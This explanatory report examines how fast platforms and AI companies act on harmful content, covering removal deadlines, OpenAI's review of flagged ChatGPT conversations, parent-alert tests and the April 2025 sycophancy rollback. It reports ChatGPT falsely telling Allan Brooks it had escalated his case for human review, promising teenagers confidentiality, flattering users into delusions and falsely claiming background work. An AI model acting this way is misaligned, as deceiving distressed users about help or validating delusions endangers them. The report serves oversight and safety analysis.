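Schneider and Rizoiu present their results as good news for regulation and Truong and colleagues present theirs as bad news, but Truong's team found the larger benefit when posts are removed after one day. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because Schneider and Rizoiu asked what removal within a day could achieve, while Truong and colleagues asked what removal achieves now, when it often takes weeks.

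Part of the gap between 60% and 13–29% may come from counting different things, since Schneider and Rizoiu's total gives a post that five people saw the same weight as one that five million saw. But the main reason is probably how fast posts spread in each model. On the two hashtags, half of the direct responses came within 7 to 14 minutes. Truong's simulation moves in steps of about a day, because the researchers based users' activity on daily posting and the chance of removal on delays in days. An illegal post has a 63% chance of removal at each step if the average delay is one day, and a 93% chance if it is nine hours. The simulation produced reductions close to those percentages.

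A model with daily steps can't show what happens in the first hour, when a post on X gets about half its engagement. The near-total reduction below nine hours is therefore probably too high for X and Facebook. The two Facebook studies are a better guide for those platforms because they followed real posts, and they suggest that removing a post after about a day prevents between a fifth and a third of its engagement.

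### Deadlines start with a complaint

The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image shared without the depicted person's consent, including an AI-generated one. The requirement took effect on 19 May 2026 and also covers known identical copies, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces it.

The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a woman on the 1st of the month, and she hears about it on the 10th and sends a request on the 11th. The platform can remove the image on the 13th, 12 days after it appeared, and still comply. A shorter deadline would help her less than finding the image sooner would. Truong and colleagues make the same point about platforms' DSA transparency reports, which give the time from notice to action but not how long the post circulated before the notice.

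The DSA requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" once they know about it, but sets no deadline in hours. Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the EU limit, but according to Truong and colleagues, that kind of limit came from older national laws. Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for the rest. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down because it threatened free expression.

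A deadline's effect on removal speed depends on whether platforms expect a penalty. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment from before the American deadline took effect. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements, which US law obliges platforms to deal with, and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

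With only 25 images in each group, the true removal rate under X's own policy could be as high as about 11%, which is still far below the rate for copyright. The result fits lead author Qiwei Li's view that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. It doesn't show how X or any other platform has behaved since May 2026, when platforms began to face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation for ignoring a valid request.

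There is still little evidence on how much harm late removal prevents. Newsroom America reported in May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites complaints from people whose request has gone unanswered for 48 hours. Complaints can expose a platform that ignores requests, but they can't show what share of requests it handles on time. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish their own figures, which would help if they included the age of each image at removal as well as the time since the request.

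### The cost of haste

A moderator with less time per post will make more mistakes, including removing lawful posts. Truong and colleagues cite a report by the Future of Free Speech project on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. Many of these disappearances weren't mistakes, since platforms can ban legal content and users delete their own comments. Still, the figures show that moderation already affects a lot of lawful speech, before any added pressure to work faster.

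The Take It Down Act also makes removal the safer choice for a platform in doubt. Techdirt notes that the law doesn't require an appeals process or penalize bad-faith requests, and Mondaq says that a platform isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. A platform can therefore lose more than $50,000 by wrongly refusing a request, but almost nothing by wrongly granting one. This bias may be worth accepting for intimate images, because leaving an unlawful one up for a week does far more damage than taking down most lawful pictures for a week. The same incentives would be much harder to defend for political speech.

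Truong and colleagues suggest immediate removal only for obviously illegal posts. The platform could limit how widely other posts circulate while moderators examine them. This is a sensible compromise because most of the exposure that a slow decision allows comes in the first hours, and a post that turns out to be lawful can return to people's feeds. Its author does lose something if the post was about the day's news.

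A platform can also leave a post up and add a correction. On X, a Community Note appears under a post once enough volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated the note helpful. That agreement takes time, so notes have the same problem as late removals. If a note appeared after 48 hours on a post that drew engagement at the same pace as those in Edelson's study, about five-sixths of the reactions would have come before it. The note could still change what later readers believe and whether they share the post, but only if they read it and care. Those who don't would still see the false claim, which a removal would have taken down.

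### After the views are gone

Removing a post a month late has almost no benefit when measured by engagement. It may still be worth doing, because some of its benefits don't depend on how many more people would have seen the post.

Removing a post late can still prevent harm by helping the platform block copies. Once a moderator has decided to remove an image, software can store a digital fingerprint of it and block matching uploads almost immediately, however long the original stayed up. But the Take It Down Act covers only identical copies, and someone with an AI image generator can produce a new picture of the same person in seconds.

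A late finding can also lead to a ban. Truong and colleagues assume in their simulation that a tenth of accounts are high-risk, and their settings imply that those accounts post about 90% of the illegal content. Neither figure was measured, but if real platforms are similar, banning an account over an old post could prevent more harm than removing the post, though the benefit lasts only until the person opens another account.

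Late reports can also help the police. Techdirt wrote in July 2026 about the arrests of people accused of using xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexual abuse images of children. Some of the arrests followed reports from X to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of such material. Such evidence is still valuable after people stop looking at a post, but the platform has to keep a copy of the image and the account's records before it deletes anything.

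The number of views is a poor measure of the harm to the person in an intimate image. A thousand strangers may have seen it in the first day, but the viewer she fears most may be an employer who searches for her name next year. Removal can't make anyone forget the image, but it can end much of her worry about who will find it next. It also helps her to know that the image has been removed, so FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) recommends giving each removal request a tracking number and sending the victim updates.

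A survivor still has to find the image, document it, report it and check whether the platform has acted. Li told Hindi that the law leaves all of this work to survivors, who must start again whenever the image appears on another website. If only one company holds the image's fingerprint, the image can still appear on other companies' sites, so the relief will last longer if platforms share fingerprints.

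## What happened when dangerous chatbot conversations were flagged for human review?

Anyone who sees a harmful post on X can report it, but a dangerous chatbot conversation usually has only one human reader, who may be in danger or planning to hurt someone. Outsiders can report a ChatGPT conversation only if someone shares it with them. Software and a trained team then review the report, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. If nobody shares the conversation, a person can help only if OpenAI's software flags the danger, a reviewer judges it correctly and the reviewer has someone to tell.

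In the best-documented case, software flagged a user's conversations as dangerous. People at OpenAI reviewed the account about eight months before the user carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police.

### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and digital fingerprints of known files to find dangerous conversations, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The classifiers work in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), so long delays are more likely after a conversation is flagged than before. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules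 or escalate the case.

For serious violations, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately, close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Escalated cases get a longer investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, it notifies the police.

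In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The human review it described at the time was for users planning to harm others, while the chatbot gave suicidal users a crisis line number. OpenAI has since added other people it may notify.

| Situation | Whom OpenAI may notify | When OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible threat to others | Police | By August 2025 |
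| Teenager with a linked parent shows signs of acute distress | Parent | September 2025 |
| OpenAI deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats | Parent | July 2026 |
| Linked teenager shows signs of an eating disorder | Parent | August 2026 |
| Adult may need support | A contact the adult chose in advance | February 2026, as a coming feature |

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes the July change, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the adult contact feature. In April, OpenAI still described the adult feature as coming soon.

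OpenAI's account of the process gives no time limit for reading a flagged conversation or calling the police. The company has committed to alerting parents in less than an hour, according to a representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

Whether reviewers can work that fast depends on how many there are. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. The backlog at such a team keeps growing. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 900. After 90 days, 9,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one will wait ten days if the team reads them in order. The team then has to hire more people, skip cases or use software to rank them.

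Reviewers also have to be looking for the right kind of danger. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while the chatbot was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. More investigators running the same searches would not have found those users.

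### Tumbler Ridge

According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026), the company's software detected the account in June 2025. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

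The killings followed in February 2026. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the person had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who come back. OpenAI then told the police about the second account.

O'Leary doesn't say how long the first account waited for a reviewer, but OpenAI made its decision about eight months before the killings. A faster reviewer using the same criteria would have made the same decision a little sooner. The failures were that OpenAI chose not to escalate the case and that the user was able to return.

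The threshold made the first failure likely. If software detects a threat early, the user may not yet have chosen a target or a date. Reviewers who must find imminent planning will tend to reject such cases, even though they give police the most time to act. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, so decisions depend heavily on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

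O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. That is probably true, but the people making this judgement know what the user went on to do, so they may be biased by hindsight. OpenAI could test the criteria more fairly by mixing this account with others it had banned for violence and giving them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The test would also show how many of the other users the reviewers would refer, and so how many people the police might visit for each dangerous one.

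The ban did too little because the user could come back. In the formula for harm averted, a ban has an effect only if the person needs that chatbot to do the harm and can't regain access. The company can also lose information by banning someone. Once the user had moved to an account that OpenAI didn't connect with the first, any reviewer who saw the second would not have known about the ban. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for telling someone, though that doesn't justify letting a dangerous person keep using the chatbot.

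Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously and find something they could lawfully do. But unlike OpenAI's reviewers, they could have visited the user, talked to the family and checked for weapons.

OpenAI may also have missed a later chance to alert the police. O'Leary writes that the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the killings. She doesn't mention anyone rereading accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If reviewers had applied the looser criteria to old bans for violence, they might have referred this account while the police still had time to act.

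In the letter, OpenAI promised Canada direct points of contact for the police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. The first two address known failures in this case. The third could help in other cases, but the software's threshold wasn't the problem here.

### The Raine lawsuit

The Tumbler Ridge account comes from OpenAI and includes admissions unfavorable to the company. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, and the two sides disagree about how to interpret the record. The parents' complaint alleges that the company's software repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that no person intervened.

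OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quotes selected parts of his chats that need more context. Its response to the court includes what it calls difficult facts about his mental health and life circumstances. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The complaint and OpenAI's account are the parties' arguments, not court findings.

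Even an undisputed count of flags wouldn't show when the software produced them or whether it alerted anyone. A company can run a classifier on old messages, as Adler did with Brooks's, so a flag in a court document may not have existed while the user was alive. If the software only stored a score, no reviewer ever had the case to overlook. OpenAI's August 2025 description of its process, with human review for threats to others, makes this plausible but doesn't prove what happened to these messages.

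Repeated flags on one account are still much stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and a user sends 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, that user will get about ten flags, and 50 would be practically impossible. But a teenager writing a long story about suicide could reach 50, because the false alarms would all have the same cause. A large number of flags is a good reason for a person to read the conversation, but we can't tell from the number alone what a reviewer would have found.

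OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a California court had coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. If the evidence shows when conversations were flagged and when anyone read them, these cases could reveal much more about the review delay than the company's published descriptions do.

### A report that ChatGPT never passed on

Allan Brooks asked for human review. His delusion developed in May 2025, shortly after OpenAI began withdrawing an overly flattering update to ChatGPT. When he finally realised that the chatbot had misled him, he wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately.

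Adler, who analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, found that ChatGPT then claimed it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, the chatbot replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. He asked for an update a few hours later, and it wrote that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

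ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't start a human review or see whether other software has flagged a conversation. Its confident answers therefore weren't evidence that anyone at the company knew about the case.

A false promise of this kind can be worse than no answer, because a person who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Brooks still wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first reply was about changing the name ChatGPT called him, and he then asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with more details and files of excerpts, but after several emails he still had no sign that anyone with the power to change things had seen his report.

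Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who get an enormous number of questions and often have no training for users in crisis. But Brooks's case shows why a support inbox needs its own way to escalate messages. He had clearly stated that the chatbot had harmed him, which software often struggles to infer, and had offered the full record. A filter for phrases such as "psychological harm" could have sent his email to someone better prepared to answer it.

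The chatbot's false claims have a simpler remedy. Adler recommends giving it an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. He mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with the police in April 2025. A service could also give users a button that actually sends the conversation to a person, but that would help only if the company had enough staff to read the conversations.

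### Do alerts reach parents?

Alerts to parents are easier to test from outside, because a tester can play both the teenager and the parent. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. At the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long notifications took to reach parents and how often the system failed to send them.

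Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute published its own answers on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

In the first of two tests, the institute's staff created more than a dozen accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, two with eating disorders, one who was self-harming and one who was suicidal. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements of the problem, but no alerts arrived.

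For the other test, staff ran hundreds of prompts about mental health on ChatGPT accounts. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts were serious enough that ChatGPT should offer a crisis resource.

| Test | Material | Alerts | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One explicit conversation each, up to an hour | 0 | – |
| One account before the launch | 990 prompts, 541 of them serious | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure |
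| Another account after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of them serious | 2 | Within an hour of testing on each topic |

The system was better than "two alerts in 450 prompts" suggests, because a good alert system would group many of those prompts together rather than send a parent 251 emails about one child. After the launch, the alerts covered both suicide or self-harm and disordered eating, and both arrived within OpenAI's target. The lack of further alerts as the conversations continued is more worrying, since a parent could take the silence to mean that the danger had passed. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child wrote the message an hour ago or, as could have happened before the launch, three days ago.

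The lack of any alerts from the new accounts is harder to interpret. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours because the company checks that it has the right adult. The check is reasonable because an alert to the wrong person could endanger a child. The institute learned of the delay only after its tests, then found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions.

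The institute doesn't report how many accounts were in each group, which affects how strong the evidence is. If 12 independent tests all fail to produce an alert, the true chance of getting one could still be as high as 22%. If only six of the accounts were ready to send alerts, it could be as high as 39%. Even 39% would mean that most explicit disclosures went unreported, but the evidence for a complete failure is weaker than it would be if all of the dozen-plus accounts had been ready to send alerts.

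The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, the feature may not help a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then describes a suicide plan for the first time. But the accounts that produced alerts had more history and had probably been linked for longer, so the tests can't fully separate the effect of history from that of time since linking. One of the alerts after the launch came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. Either the account had an earlier history or the system needed less of it than the "weeks" the institute describes. The institute could settle the question by linking new accounts for a week, using them only for homework and then entering a single explicit disclosure in each.

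The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some products it evaluates. OpenAI also lists Common Sense Media among its partners. These ties are a reason to look closely at the methods, but they don't suggest an obvious bias against OpenAI, and the institute published enough detail for others to repeat most of the work.

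Smaller services can respond faster. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, so it would need far more callers to handle false alarms. Still, 15 minutes is a useful benchmark, since a teenager in immediate danger may need help that quickly and an email that arrives within an hour may go unread until morning.

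Alerts can't help if the accounts aren't linked or if the teenager has registered as an adult. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are automatically placed in the teen version if its software estimates that they are under 18. But in the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

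OpenAI published its first report on teenage users the day the test results came out. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about excessive use, but they don't measure whether alerts work, and the testers needed less than five minutes to make an explicit disclosure.

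OpenAI also found that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Many conversations end within any given five minutes even without a reminder, so measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar teenagers who didn't see it.

### Who else should know?

The tests also showed that OpenAI's promises to parents conflict with what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT promises teenagers not to tell anyone about their conversations. If a parent then gets an alert, the chatbot has misled the teenager, and if no alert goes out, the parent has relied on a protection that didn't work. OpenAI could avoid misleading teenagers by having ChatGPT explain when a parent may hear about a conversation. Some teenagers would probably say less as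 a result, which is the main difficulty in the wider dispute over when a company should break a user's confidence.

People who want chatbot companies to report dangerous conversations often speak of a "duty to warn", a term from psychotherapy. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists who find a patient to be a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The best argument for a similar duty on chatbot companies is that they may be the only ones who know about the danger. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

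Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later discovered that ChatGPT had also helped edit the suicide note, Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Some people ask for help with a fictional note, but a reviewer with the rest of the conversation could probably have recognized that this one was real. OpenAI's planned contact feature for adults might not have helped, because someone hiding their distress from everyone close to them may not nominate any of them to receive a warning.

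The best argument against warning others is that people may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will hear. If they expect a call to their family or the police, some will stop, and the chatbot can't direct them to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 suicidal people confide in a chatbot that alerts nobody, and it persuades 100 of them to seek help. Under a policy of warning others, only 500 still confide, and the chatbot persuades 50 of them. For the policy to do better, the warnings must lead to help for more than 50 of the other 450, or about one in nine. If only a tenth of people stopped confiding, helping about one in 80 of the others would be enough. Settling the dispute requires at least a rough estimate of how many people would stop confiding and how often warnings lead to help, and individual tragedies can't provide either.

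Another objection is over-reporting. Even with the generous accuracy assumed earlier for ChatGPT, about seven in eight alerts about suicidal planning would be false. Human reviewers can remove many of these before anyone makes a call, but they have less information than a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions. A law that punished companies for missed warnings but not for mistaken ones would also encourage them to report when in doubt, much as the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to remove lawful pictures.

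Privacy is a weaker reason for not reading conversations than for not telling a third party about them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. A company that accepts this intrusion to improve its product can't easily argue that reading for signs of danger is too intrusive, though it can still argue that telling a third party is much more so.

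Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company relies on expert guidance but that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. Reiley rejected this answer and called on OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Such research could show whether reviewers would have had time to act. Like Adler's classifier test on Brooks's messages, it would need a comparison with ordinary conversations.

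Much of the dispute treats a warning as a single act, although a text to a chosen friend and a police officer at the door have very different costs. Let B be the harm that an intervention prevents when the danger is real, and C the harm it causes when the alarm is false. If p is the probability that the danger is real, intervening does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

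If a mistaken phone call from a counsellor does a hundredth as much harm as a justified call prevents, the call is worth making when the probability of real danger is above about 1%. If a mistaken police visit does a quarter as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold is 20%. In the earlier calculation, 13% of alerts were true, so the service should arrange the phone call but not the police visit, unless a reviewer finds something that raises the probability above 20%.

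According to O'Leary, OpenAI's reviewers were deciding in June 2025 whether to only ban the user or also refer the user to the police. Having a specialist in threats of violence assess the case, with a set date to review it again, would have given them a further step to take with a user who seemed dangerous enough to ban but not yet dangerous enough to report.

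## Can a late finding protect the next user?

A reviewer who comes too late to help one user can often still help others, because an AI service runs the same software for everyone. A nurse on a telephone helpline who wrongly believes ibuprofen is safe with warfarin puts her own callers at risk, but probably not her colleagues'. If a chatbot has the same fault, everyone who takes warfarin and asks it about ibuprofen is at risk until someone changes the software.

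Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people who take warfarin ask a health chatbot about ibuprofen each day and 30% of them, or 60 people, get the wrong answer. The nurse who phoned the woman with the sore back protected one person. If she also reports the error, and her report leads to a fix within a week instead of after three months, about 5,000 people will avoid the wrong answer.

### From one error to a fix

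To confirm the error, a pharmacist checks the answer and a tester asks the chatbot the same question again. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so one repeat isn't enough. If the chatbot gets the question wrong 30% of the time, three tries would all be right about a third of the time, and the tester might wrongly close the case. Ten tries would all be right only about 3% of the time. A report can also stall before testing if it stays with someone who can't investigate it, as Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI did.

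If the harm could happen quickly and a phone call would take little effort, the service should contact the person affected before it finishes confirming the error. It can't do this if its logs are anonymous, as the statistics tutors' logs were.

The next step is a look-back, a search through past outputs for other people affected by the same error. A search for "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" would miss people who used a brand name, wrote "blood thinner" or mentioned warfarin only in an earlier conversation. The look-back should cover all outputs since the day the fault began, which may be the day of a software update.

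In the example, the chatbot gave 420 people the wrong answer in the past week. If the search finds 80% of them and each call takes ten minutes, seven nurses can phone all 336 in one working day. These people should come first because many will still be taking the tablets. Look-backs stall when the company has deleted the conversations or considers the matter closed once the original user is safe.

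The same wrong answer can have several causes. The model may not have learned about the interaction, its instructions may tell it to keep answers short, or the mention of warfarin may have dropped out of a long conversation. More training on drug interactions would help only with the first. Investigators will struggle to find the cause unless the service has kept the model version, instructions and any documents used for that answer.

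A service can start protecting users before anyone knows what caused an error. It could send every question about blood thinners to a nurse while engineers work on a permanent fix, or withdraw the chatbot if it doesn't have enough nurses. Reviewers may lack the authority to order either step, and the people who have it may be reluctant to withdraw a popular product.

To check the change, testers should ask the original question and many variations of it. By the rule of three, 300 right answers in a row would mean the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still allow two wrong answers a day. They should also ask about related subjects, since an overcorrected chatbot might tell people on warfarin to avoid every painkiller. Reviewers then need to read a sample of real conversations, because users phrase questions in ways testers don't expect. The team may be tempted to skip this because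 the fix is already live and they have other work.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to take several of these steps in a hurry after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

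Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users. According to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt off, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users in the A/B test liked it.

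In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison considers this the biggest mistake. The A/B test's figures couldn't have settled the matter, because people often like flattery, but reading the trial conversations might have. If a tenth of them were badly sycophantic, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have included some, and reviewers who knew what to look for could have found the fault before launch.

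OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon complained of uncritical praise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot said it had potential.

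By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Full exposure therefore lasted about four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a rare harm could have affected many people in that time. If, hypothetically, the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people.

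OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

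The rollback removed the worst version, but some of the sycophancy remained. OpenAI restored a version from late March to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Brooks's delusion developed in May, after the rollback.

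Users who recognised and disliked the flattery had alerted OpenAI by complaining, but those who believed it had little reason to complain. The company was unlikely to find them on its own, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Neither of its statements mentions going back to look for users the update might have harmed.

After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Comparable samples from before and after the rollback would have shown how much it helped.

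Later changes went further. GPT-5 was less validating, and Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found in October that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still couldn't detect harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation, as Brooks's delusion did. OpenAI says it has made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Commercial pressure could make that promise hard to keep. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures that had favoured the sycophantic update.

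### Searching old conversations for unknown faults

Tests for sycophancy won't find other kinds of fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models as "AI judges" to look for faults nobody has defined in advance. The judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood worsened. They then consider whether ChatGPT might have caused this by doing something wrong, support their diagnosis with quotations, and group the results into common themes. The method relies on people reacting to a bad answer even if they don't realise what is wrong with it.

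The judges found varied faults across millions of conversations. ChatGPT told a user who had just felt a strong earthquake that there was no evidence of one in the area, because it relied on outdated sources. It told another user that it was working in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. It also helped someone escalate attempts to make a girl cry, and polished a gift card request that looked like a romance scam. In one conversation, it ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question.

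Late review can work better than early review, as one case shows. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to delete single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost their data. A reviewer who saw the code before the user ran it might have thought it did what the user wanted.

Sheahan compared the judges with human experts by having the judges rate each problem from 0 to 7 in conversations the experts had labelled for severity. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings, followed by the older models o3 and then o1. The newer models also had higher F1 scores, mainly because they found more of the real problems. But the test contained a larger share of problem conversations than ordinary traffic does, so a judge would probably raise more false alarms per real problem in everyday use.

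A drop in mood is also only a modest clue. Conversations with such a drop were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. If, hypothetically, a tenth of conversations included one, they would contain only about 18% of the conversations that break the rules. A service that uses this method therefore still needs to review a random sample of the rest.

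The method might have worked poorly on the April update in particular, because flattery tends to improve people's mood. Brooks's distress became obvious only when he stopped believing the chatbot. The judges may also share blind spots with the models they check, since OpenAI trained both.

To check the method, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for different models with what OpenAI and its users already knew. The judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. This is good evidence that the judges detect real patterns, though known differences are easier to find than faults nobody suspects.

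### When an update makes a review out of date

A review can quickly become outdated when a company updates its model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Suppose reviewers read 250 random answers a week and find no serious error in ten weeks. By the rule of three, the rate of serious errors is then probably below 0.12%. If the company updates the model the next day, that limit doesn't apply to the new version. After another week without a serious error, reviewers could rule out only rates above 1.2% for the new version.

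Reviews of an old version still have some value, since the new version usually has much in common with it. The company can also turn every confirmed error into a test and run all the tests before each release. This protects later users from old faults that return, but it can't detect new ones. Reviewers should therefore read more outputs in the first days after an update, when they know least about the new version and finding a fault can protect the most users.

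Reviewers need to know which version of the model produced each answer to interpret the results. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An outside reviewer who doesn't know about an update could easily combine results from two models.

### What the law requires after a finding

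Several laws and codes set deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
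| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for some urgent cases |
| US medical device rules | Hospitals and similar facilities | 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries |

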